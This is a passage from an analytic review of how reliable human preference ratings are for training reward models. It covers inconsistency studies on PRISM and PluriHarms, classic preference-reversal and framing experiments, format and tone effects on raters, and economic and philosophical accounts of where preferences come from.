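They tested this on two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records people's conversations with 21 language models and their ratings of the replies on a slider that stores scores from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. Neither dataset consists of pairwise choices, and the PluriHarms raters didn't see any responses.

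Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one rater had scored very similar content twice. They measured similarity with a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, and required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

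Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. The texts in the other 71 differed at least slightly, which may justify some of the differences in score.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report much higher figures for PRISM. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and a wider search with the same similarity threshold found 24,138 inconsistent pairs among 43,933 (54.9%). These figures are much less informative, because most of the pairs are almost certainly different replies to one message, which raters are supposed to score on their merits. PRISM contains 27,172 messages from users, of which 26,673 are distinct, so raters can't have produced tens of thousands of near-identical pairs by repeating themselves. The 56.4% probably comes from the same wider search.

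The strictest test kept only pairs with the same prompt, response and model. That left 44 pairs with scores that differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by judging the type of content, the quality of the response and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

| Classification | Pairs | One rater's scores for the same reply |
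|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement about insurrection |

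All 44 pairs were selected because their scores differed, so the percentages describe only inconsistent pairs. The 57% doesn't measure the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they can't estimate.

The classification is also partly circular. The main criterion for a non-attitude was that the content offered no plausible basis for a preference, and all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, counted as non-attitudes. None of the four value-laden pairs did. The clearest examples therefore come from small talk, where errors matter least, rather than from the moral and political judgements that worried Ghafouri and colleagues.

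The raters may not have scored these replies on separate occasions. After the opening message of a PRISM conversation, the rater scores two replies from the same model to each further message. The model sometimes writes the same short reply twice, so the rater sees two identical texts side by side. One of the 44 pairs is a reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" in a conversation about slavery. The model probably produced that reply twice in one turn, since otherwise the rater must have had the same conversation twice. Scoring identical texts 31 points apart on one screen clearly shows noise, but it isn't evidence about how long an opinion lasts.

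### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of similar prompts, and 90 to 100 raters scored each pair. Raters saw the prompts in random order and typically finished in about an hour, so this tests the effect of wording more than the effect of time.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs were equivalent in meaning. In each of the other four, they expected one prompt to get a higher harm score. For example, asking what personal details a named school keeps about its pupils should score higher than asking how it records grades. About half the raters scored it more than 15 points higher. The count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes these raters' scores, although the closer analysis treats them as correct. Across all four pairs, such scores account for about 106 of the 240, or 44%.

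The equivalent pairs are a better test. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 observations and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, both prompts asked how to manipulate the boron controls of a nuclear reactor, and one rater gave 100 to the version that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the version that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown.

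Whether such prompts are equivalent is a matter of judgement. Raters as a group scored the "alarms" version 15 points higher than the version about maximising power, so many of them may have read the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering. Another of the three pairs consisted of two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Scores for both averaged about 6, which left little room for large differences between a rater's two scores, and only 5% of raters had one.

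The remaining pair, about reverse-engineering software to find security flaws, is the most convincing. The average scores for the two versions were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), so a developer who looked only at the averages would have missed that 22.2% of raters scored the versions more than 30 points apart, presumably in both directions.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdicts?

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on another measure of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five prompts, they then computed

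$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the rater's scores in random sets of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The average ratio was below 1, so most raters' scores were somewhat more consistent within a theme.

The simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half voted. Removing the less consistent raters therefore changed 11.3% of the verdicts, not the published 18.6%, which appears to be the two counts added together (28 of 150). Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test a random half of the raters,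 which would also change some close verdicts.

They also found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and concluded that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. The paper describes the 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes, but removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only half that difference, or 6.6 points.

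A more serious problem with the ratio is that it doesn't use repeated questions. Li and colleagues chose prompts with many different levels of harm, so a rater who distinguishes them well should give widely spread scores within a theme. Yet the ratio makes that rater look less consistent than one who gives every prompt in the theme 95.

The upper limit of the scale adds to this effect. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A strict rater would score each prompt 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so the strict rater's scores are 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 800 for the lenient rater and 256 for the strict one. Dividing by each rater's own baseline corrects only part of this when the prompts in a theme are more harmful than average. At least part of the link between consistency and strictness is therefore likely to be a result of the arithmetic.

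Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Is it just carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies depend on content and wording, which wouldn't happen if raters were clicking at random. This is a good answer to the idea that a few bad raters cause the problem. Their finding that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict a rater's ratio supports it.

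It is a weaker answer to ordinary lapses in attention, because a conscientious rater may stop caring by the twentieth greeting, and those errors would also depend on content. The reward model gets a meaningless answer whether the rater is inattentive or has no opinion. Shorter sessions may fix the first problem but not the second.

Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that one noise term can't replace finding out what caused the noise. They would discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask a better question where wording drives the answer, and rewrite the instructions where raters misunderstood the task.

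### Asking for the same comparison again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides more direct evidence, but only a little. In the study, people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal details. Participants could call either answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

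The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

About 18% of the judgements in the study were ties, and a switch to "about the same" presumably counted as a change, so a rater who answered at random would pick the same side again about 41% of the time rather than 50%. Even the slight preferences therefore seem to contain some information.

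The sample is so small that the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because only ten people made all the choices. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could easily have arisen by chance, although the Bradley-Terry model would predict such a gap. If people waver more when two answers are close in quality, slight preferences should be harder to repeat.

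A repeat rate of 68% isn't enough to tell how many of the answers are non-attitudes. If we ignore ties, raters might lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, or they might have a settled preference on 36% of the pairs and answer the rest at random. Asking a third time wouldn't separate these cases, because both would produce three matching answers 52% of the time. If raters were asked four times, all four answers would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second, so a study would need many pairs to tell them apart.

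The repeat rate also limits how well any reward model can do. If raters repeat 73.9% of their strong preferences, even a perfect model of their leanings would predict only 74% to 85% of single choices, depending on which of these two patterns is closer to the truth. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which is much closer to the best possible score than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

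Raters can be much more consistent on other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two responses were, then showed them some of the same pairs after a substantial delay and in reverse order. It reports high consistency. But this result doesn't carry over to preference data, because similarity is a narrower question and raters have less room to change which considerations they count.

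### What unstable answers do to the scores

Unstable answers do limited damage if they are equally likely to favour either response, because they shrink the score gap between the responses without reversing their order. Suppose raters would choose A over B 90% of the time if they thought about it, which is a score gap of 2.20. If 40% of the answers are coin tosses instead, A wins $0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.5=74\%$ of comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.05. For a closer pair that splits 60 to 40, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

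More data reduces the random error in these figures, but the coin tosses still shrink the gaps. The developer also needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to identify the better response with the same confidence. Smaller gaps make the policy move less, much as a larger KL penalty would, so a developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$.

This reassurance depends on the coin tosses being spread evenly over people with different views. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the B group always choose B, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the A group's answers are coin tosses, A wins a fraction $0.6-0.3\varepsilon$ of comparisons. B wins most comparisons once $\varepsilon$ exceeds one third. Every error is random, but the result favours the people who feel surer of their opinion. That may be acceptable if the others don't much care, but not if they care and find the comparison harder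 to judge.

Errors that lean in one direction are worse. Suppose raters who carefully compare a short response with a long one prefer the short one 60% of the time, but 40% of all answers come from raters who don't really compare them and pick the long one 80% of the time. The short response then wins only $0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.2=44\%$ of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the model may still rank the short response first by luck. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the model will almost certainly rank the long response first. Developers can offset a bias towards one screen position by randomising where each response appears, but they can't randomise a response's length.

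Comparing estimates from two random halves of the data is a common check on data quality, but it doesn't show whether individual raters change their answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, ran this check over repeated random splits. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. This is good evidence that similar raters would produce the same overall result. But an average over many people can be very reproducible even when individuals waver, and a bias that raters share will appear in both halves.

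### Checks and their cost

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of checking. In the cheapest, the developer repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's items, either in a later session or at least 20 items later. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify a rater who clicks at random but not to rank raters by reliability. A rater who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats.

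The next level adds reworded versions of 10% to 15% of the items and raises the overall cost by 15% to 25%. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 1,000 pairs of equivalent wordings would take two to four hours of skilled work. That is at most about 14 seconds per pair, which seems very optimistic given how debatable the reactor prompts turned out to be.

At the most thorough level, the same raters judge 20% to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks. The developer also varies the order of the items, tests whether groups interpret them differently and interviews some of the raters. This adds at least 50% to the cost and can roughly double it, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it mainly for high-stakes projects and datasets that many people will use.

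They suggest several uses for the results, such as excluding unreliable raters or giving their answers less weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the usual loss for comparison $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is lower if the rater or the item proved unreliable. If firm opinions are more common on one side of a dispute, weighting by consistency gives that side extra influence. Raters who received many close pairs will look unreliable unless the developer compares them with others who judged similar pairs.

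Discarding slight preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its main tests, also tends to make a reward model overestimate small gaps between responses. Raters' inconsistent answers about two similar responses correctly indicate that the gap is small, and a model trained only on strong preferences lacks that evidence.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily meaningful, either. A rater who always picks the longer response will pass every retest. So will one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "practical", as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They also recommend offering an "unsure" option, which would identify some non-attitudes without repeating questions, but only if raters are willing to use it.

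Assessing a whole dataset takes fewer repeats than assessing each rater. Five hundred repeats, spread over many raters, are enough to estimate the average repeat rate to within about 4 percentage points. The developer can then compare this rate with the agreement between raters on the same pairs, using the formula at the start of this section. Suppose two raters disagree 27% of the time, and one rater who answers twice gives different answers 20% of the time. Wavering then accounts for 20 of the 27 points, and settled differences between people account for the other 7. Methods that protect groups or fit a reward model to each person can use only those 7 points.

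## How much does the way of asking shape the answer?

A rater who gives the same answer on every retest might still give the opposite answer if the developer asked differently. Retests can't show this because they repeat the same question. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1970s by asking people about the same options in two ways, either of which should show which option they prefer.

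### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. This is one of the pairs:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

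The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. A student who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But on average, the students asked 7 cents less than the expected value for the safer bets and $3.56 more than the expected value for the long shots. Based on those averages, a student would ask $3.88 for the safer bet in the table and $7.50 for the long shot.

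Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, by putting a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the poor odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The difference in possible losses predicted only which bet people chose, and the ratio of possible winnings predicted only how they priced the bets.

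The reversals also occurred when people played for real money. Fourteen students made each decision three times and played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six of them always reversed and five sometimes did. When an interviewer explained the inconsistency to eleven of the students, six soon changed an answer, and three did so only after learning how someone could use their prices to take points from them repeatedly. The other two kept their answers. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

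Ordinary wavering doesn't explain these results. Suppose each person truly prefers the safer bet with probability $p$, makes an error with probability $r$ when choosing, and makes one with probability $s$ when pricing. The two kinds of reversal then have these probabilities:

$$P(\text{choose safer, price long shot higher})=p(1-r)s+(1-p)\,r(1-s)$$

$$P(\text{choose long shot, price safer higher})=p\,r(1-s)+(1-p)(1-r)s$$

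The observed rates were 42.5% and 3.1%. To fit the full set of answers, $p(1-p)$ would have to be about 0.295, but this product can't exceed 0.25 for any probability $p$.

The test assumes that error rates are the same whichever bet a person prefers. Without that assumption, noise could produce the figures, but only if the people who preferred the long shot chose almost at random, picking the safer bet 48% of the time. That seems unlikely, because when students chose the safer bet and then reversed, they had rated the strength of their preference at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

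People may value the parts of a bet consistently and still order the bets inconsistently. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ordered bets differently when they rated how attractive the bets were than when they priced them. Under some conditions, the same personal scales for probability and payoff could explain both orders, provided that people added the two values when rating and multiplied them when pricing. For example, suppose a safe bet scores 0.9 on the probability scale and 0.3 on the payoff scale, and a long shot scores 0.4 and 0.7. The safe bet would get the higher rating because its sum is higher (1.2 against 1.1), but the long shot would get the higher price because its product is higher (0.28 against 0.27).

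### The same outcomes in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described the same choice in different ways. In one version, they asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option.

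A separate group of 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. Only 22% chose the certain option. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently with the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain but accept them to escape losses.

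A sceptic could object that "200 people will be saved" doesn't strictly mean that the other 400 will die. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices are better, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, but only 3% of people made them. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one.

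People can rank the same options in opposite orders when asked in two valid ways, which is the main evidence that they construct preferences while answering. Constructed preferences can easily stay the same on a retest, because the same question tends to bring up the same considerations.

The way of asking matters most when two options are close or have different merits. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets on expected value, and nobody picked the worse combination once it was clearly worse, so these experiments don't show that every preference depends on how the question is asked. Many pairs of chatbot answers are close or have different merits, but not pairs in which one answer is simply wrong.

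### Ratings against comparisons

Raters can score responses one at a time instead of comparing them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested both methods on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen raters scored single responses from 1 to 7. Thirteen raters, apparently a different group, compared the pairs and could call a tie. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined three of the four answers.

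After the researchers converted the scores into preferences, the two methods gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs. In most of these cases (45.0% of all pairs), one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is bound to happen often with a seven-point scale. The methods named opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or 34% of the pairs for which both named a winner.

Some of this disagreement comes from the raters rather than the format. When a fourth person compared a pair, their answer matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one of the two was a tie. Two groups using the same format would therefore also have disagreed often, and we would need to know how often to tell how much the format adds. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, giving different verdicts 58% of the time and opposite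 winners 8.9% of the time. Differences between people can't explain those figures, but a language model's inconsistencies may not resemble a person's.

Bansal and colleagues think raters attend to different qualities when scoring responses than when comparing them, but their evidence is mixed. They write in their summary that people scored dense responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, though, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them marked the denser one down.

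The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human raters judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers side by side, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they scored answers separately, the two reward models improved the win rate by effectively the same amount, 5.0 and 4.3 points. Training on comparisons had an advantage only when the evaluators also made comparisons, and that advantage was only about two standard errors.

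The way of asking matters for reward models because raters compare two answers, while users normally read one at a time. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said his view of a bet changed when he priced it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". A Bradley-Terry model learns from whatever stands out in the comparison, such as one answer being longer, but a user who sees only one answer may not notice or care about that difference.

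### Confident answers

The tone of a response can influence raters much as the wording of a question can. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of raters scored the quality of the answers, another checked them for errors, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

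| Style | Answers in which raters found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters' order is the reverse of the researchers'. Raters found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which probably contained the most. The researchers' percentages come from at most about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between the researchers' and the raters' findings is far too large to be.

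Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't prove that a confident tone raises the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The error counts are stronger evidence, because raters were supposed to check facts against Wikipedia or Google whatever the tone.

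Hosking and colleagues also found that when raters checked a list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who never saw the list. A developer who adds a checklist may get more careful judgements, but the items on the list will also count for more.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also judge a response by what they expect the system to do with it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who doubts that the trained car will drive perfectly has good reason to prefer the inland road, even after watching a video of the car driving the cliff road safely.

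One experiment used simulated driving videos to test whether what people see beforehand changes their preferences. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of videos in which both cars drove legally but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$).

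The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either group. The researchers analysed only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident, and kept 138 of the 259 participants after attention checks and balancing the groups. The result is decent evidence that beliefs can shift preferences, but it doesn't reliably show how much they do so in ordinary data collection.

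Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge with the trained system's real abilities in mind. In their simulations, an agent that sometimes moved at random learned from the preferences of artificial raters, who held different beliefs about how often it did so. Correct beliefs gave the best results at three of the agent's four actual levels of randomness. At the other level, 10%, the agent did better when the raters wrongly believed it was perfect. Accurate beliefs therefore usually seem to work best, but not always.

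Some raters use their answers to teach the system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Treiman and co-authors in which people who knew their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm in it. Their recorded choices then show how they want the system to behave, which may differ from how they would behave or what they would enjoy.

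### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the influence of the question to try to make people choose as the preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that describes how people choose. Their experiments use a delivery game in which each move costs a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. Every participant learns these rules, so the researchers know the true reward, which nobody does for chatbot answers.

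A rater comparing short clips of this game could sensibly add up the points earned within each clip or judge how close each clip came to the best possible play. Suppose the car makes a three-move detour for two coins in one clip and drives three squares straight towards the goal in the other. The detour scores −1 and the direct route −3. But if the detour leaves the car six moves further from the goal, the direct route is the better play by four points. The same rater, using the same rules, could reasonably prefer either clip.

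In one experiment, researchers showed some participants the points earned in each clip and others how far the clip fell short of best play, without telling anyone to use the numbers. In both groups, choices fit the preference model based on the number they saw significantly better than the choices of people who saw no numbers. The reward functions learned from these choices also generally led to good play more often. A real developer can't show such numbers, because computing them requires the reward the developer is trying to learn.

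A more practical experiment trained people to judge by one measure or the other and worded the question to match. With ten people per group, both kinds of training made people's preferences fit the assumed model more closely. But the reward functions learned from people trained to add up points performed comparatively poorly, so a closer fit doesn't guarantee a better reward function. When people trained in one game and then judged another, only the training to add up points carried over. Changing the question alone had significant effects only for some models and settings.

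Most reward models for chatbots score a single answer, so the difference between the two measures rarely arises. It matters more for an agent that works through many steps, where a rater could judge either the results so far or the quality of the decisions. The experiments also suggest that, even with ordinary chatbot data, a good fit to a Bradley-Terry model may not reflect what raters want. A developer could get an almost perfect fit by training all the raters to pick the longer answer.

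### Two readings of "helpful"

Raters who see the same screen can also interpret the question differently. Buyl and co-authors (2025), cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that raters have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness, and that their judgements often vary.

Suppose every rater agrees that a long answer is more informative and a short one more practical. The developer asks which is more helpful, and by "helpful" means "practical". If 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean "informative", the long answer wins 60% of the comparisons, even though every rater would have chosen the short answer if they had understood the question as the developer did.

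Each rater would answer consistently on every retest, while two randomly chosen raters would disagree 48% of the time. Under the check at the end of the previous section, all of this disagreement would count as settled differences between people. A method that protects groups would then identify two groups with opposite tastes, when they differ only in how they read a word. The equivalent-wording test that Ghafouri and colleagues ran might not reveal this either, because a rater can apply their own interpretation to both versions.

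A developer can find the cause of a disagreement by defining the term for half of the raters. If the disagreement disappears among them, it came from different readings of the term. If it persists, the raters probably have different priorities. Asking separately which answer is more informative and which is more practical also helps, but raters don't always judge each criterion independently. Hosking and colleagues asked people to judge factual accuracy without regard to the request. When the researchers included answers to a different request, raters marked those answers as less accurate as well as less relevant.

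### Can random utility absorb the context?

A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that it already treats a rater's impression of a response as partly random, as all random utility models do, and that context can be one source of the variation. Let $q(c)$ be the share of comparisons that raters make in context $c$, and let $\Delta_c$ be the difference in utility between the two responses in that context. Then

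$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_c q(c)\,\sigma(\Delta_c)$$

A single score gap can reproduce this overall probability for any one pair, so the developer doesn't have to know the contexts.

The reply works well when the contexts reflect real considerations. Suppose 72% of people in a hurry prefer a short answer, compared with 22% of people with time to read. If half of the raters are in a hurry, the short answer wins 47% of comparisons. If 80% are in a hurry, it wins 62%. This change in the winner is correct if users are in a hurry as often as raters are, because most users then prefer the short answer. A developer who knows which users are in a hurry can do better by including that in the prompt.

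In the disease problem, the certain option won 72% of votes when the options were described in terms of lives saved and 22% when they were described in terms of deaths. A developer who used each wording half of the time would expect the certain option to win 47% of comparisons, while one who used the lives-saved wording in 80% of the questions would expect 62%. Here, the winner depends on how often the developer used each wording, which has no bearing on what users need.

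Most projects probably show all raters much the same wording and layout, so any effect these have pushes everybody's answers in the same direction. That effect doesn't look like noise, and it ends up in the fitted scores as if it were a property of the responses. Varying the wording and format at random would at least reveal the pairs whose winner depends on them. A modeller could also fit separate utilities for each format, which would accommodate Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals, but the developer would still have to decide which set to train on.

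Some influences on raters are partly legitimate. A firm tone can improve an answer, but it shouldn't lead a rater to accept a false claim, so developers need to check facts separately. A rater who doubts a car's driving has good reason to prefer the inland road only if the car does drive badly. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals while they work.

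## In what sense are preferences formed within social relations?

Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets suggest that people partly construct their preferences while answering a question. Economists and political theorists have argued for longer about the origins of the wants people have before anyone asks about them. The claim that preferences are social can mean that people judge their own wants by values they share with others, or that they want things because of what others want or expect. It can also mean that people stop wanting what they can't have, or that powerful people and institutions shape what they want. These claims rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

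### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) took the best-known opposing position. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes, and economists had usually taken this to mean that an explanation stops once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are the same for everybody and will still be there next year. On this view, if two people behave differently, the economist has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

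Their method separates what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household uses concert tickets, time and skill to produce something they call music appreciation. Its utility function, $U(M,Z)$, contains only appreciation $M$ and other home-made products $Z$. The appreciation produced in period $j$ depends on listening time $t_j$ and skill $S_j$, and skill depends on past appreciation and on education $E_j$:

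$$M_j=M(t_j,S_j),\qquad S_j=h(M_{j-1},M_{j-2},\dots,E_j)$$

Suppose an hour of a woman's time is worth $20, and an hour of listening to music gives her one unit of appreciation as a beginner and two units after some years of practice. The cost of a unit falls from $20 to $10, so she consumes more appreciation. Her utility function $U$ has not changed, though her friends would say she had acquired a taste for music.

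Past use of heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose makes later euphoria more expensive to produce, so the user gets less euphoria. Heroin use still rises if demand for euphoria barely responds to its price, because each unit of euphoria now takes more heroin.

Even fashion fits the scheme. People want social distinction, $R_i=D_i+h_i$, where $D_i$ comes from their social surroundings and $h_i$ from their own efforts. When the neighbours buy new clothes, $D_i$ falls. If it falls from 4 to 1, someone who wants to keep a total of 10 must raise $h_i$ from 6 to 9, perhaps by buying the same clothes. The model is social, but other people affect only how much effort distinction takes, not how much a person wants it.

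Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask economists to judge it by its usefulness. They also claim that assumptions about differing tastes had never explained any significant behaviour. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation* (2014) applied their framework in a field experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities, and reported that individuals differed considerably in indicators such as risk-taking and competitiveness. Stigler and Becker could consistently reply that these are behaviours to explain rather than underlying tastes, but that reply makes their thesis very hard to test.

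### Preferences about preferences

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on such cases in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but wants to act on a different desire. A "wanton," in Frankfurt's terms, acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. Frankfurt thought that only human beings can evaluate their own desires in this way.

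In *Against Parsimony*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1985) used the same idea, which he called metapreferences, to criticise his own discipline. He objected to a science built on the "self-interested, isolated individual". He separated impulsive changes of taste from changes that follow reflection, and argued that economists had considered only the impulsive kind. On his account, people treat a preference as a value, rather than a mere taste, once they start arguing about it with others or with themselves.

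According to this argument, people evaluate their wants, which requires standards such as health, honesty or fairness. They learn these standards from other people and have to defend them to others. The wants they keep after reflection are therefore partly a social product.

In Hirschman's example, a pollution tax and a legal ban cost a factory the same amount, so a simple economic model predicts the same response to both. But a ban also marks polluting as wrong, which may change whether the managers want to pollute at all. Stigler and Becker would treat both policies as a change in price, so their approach would miss this difference unless they added a further product, such as a clear conscience.

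Hirschman looked for metapreferences in episodes of change, when people give up a habit or take up a cause. He did so because a metapreference that never affects conduct is hard to tell from idle talk, and one that always agrees with conduct adds nothing to the explanation. *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) reports that later experiments broadly support him, in particular by showing that preferences change under reflection. It also finds evidence that life in market societies changes preferences for both better and worse.

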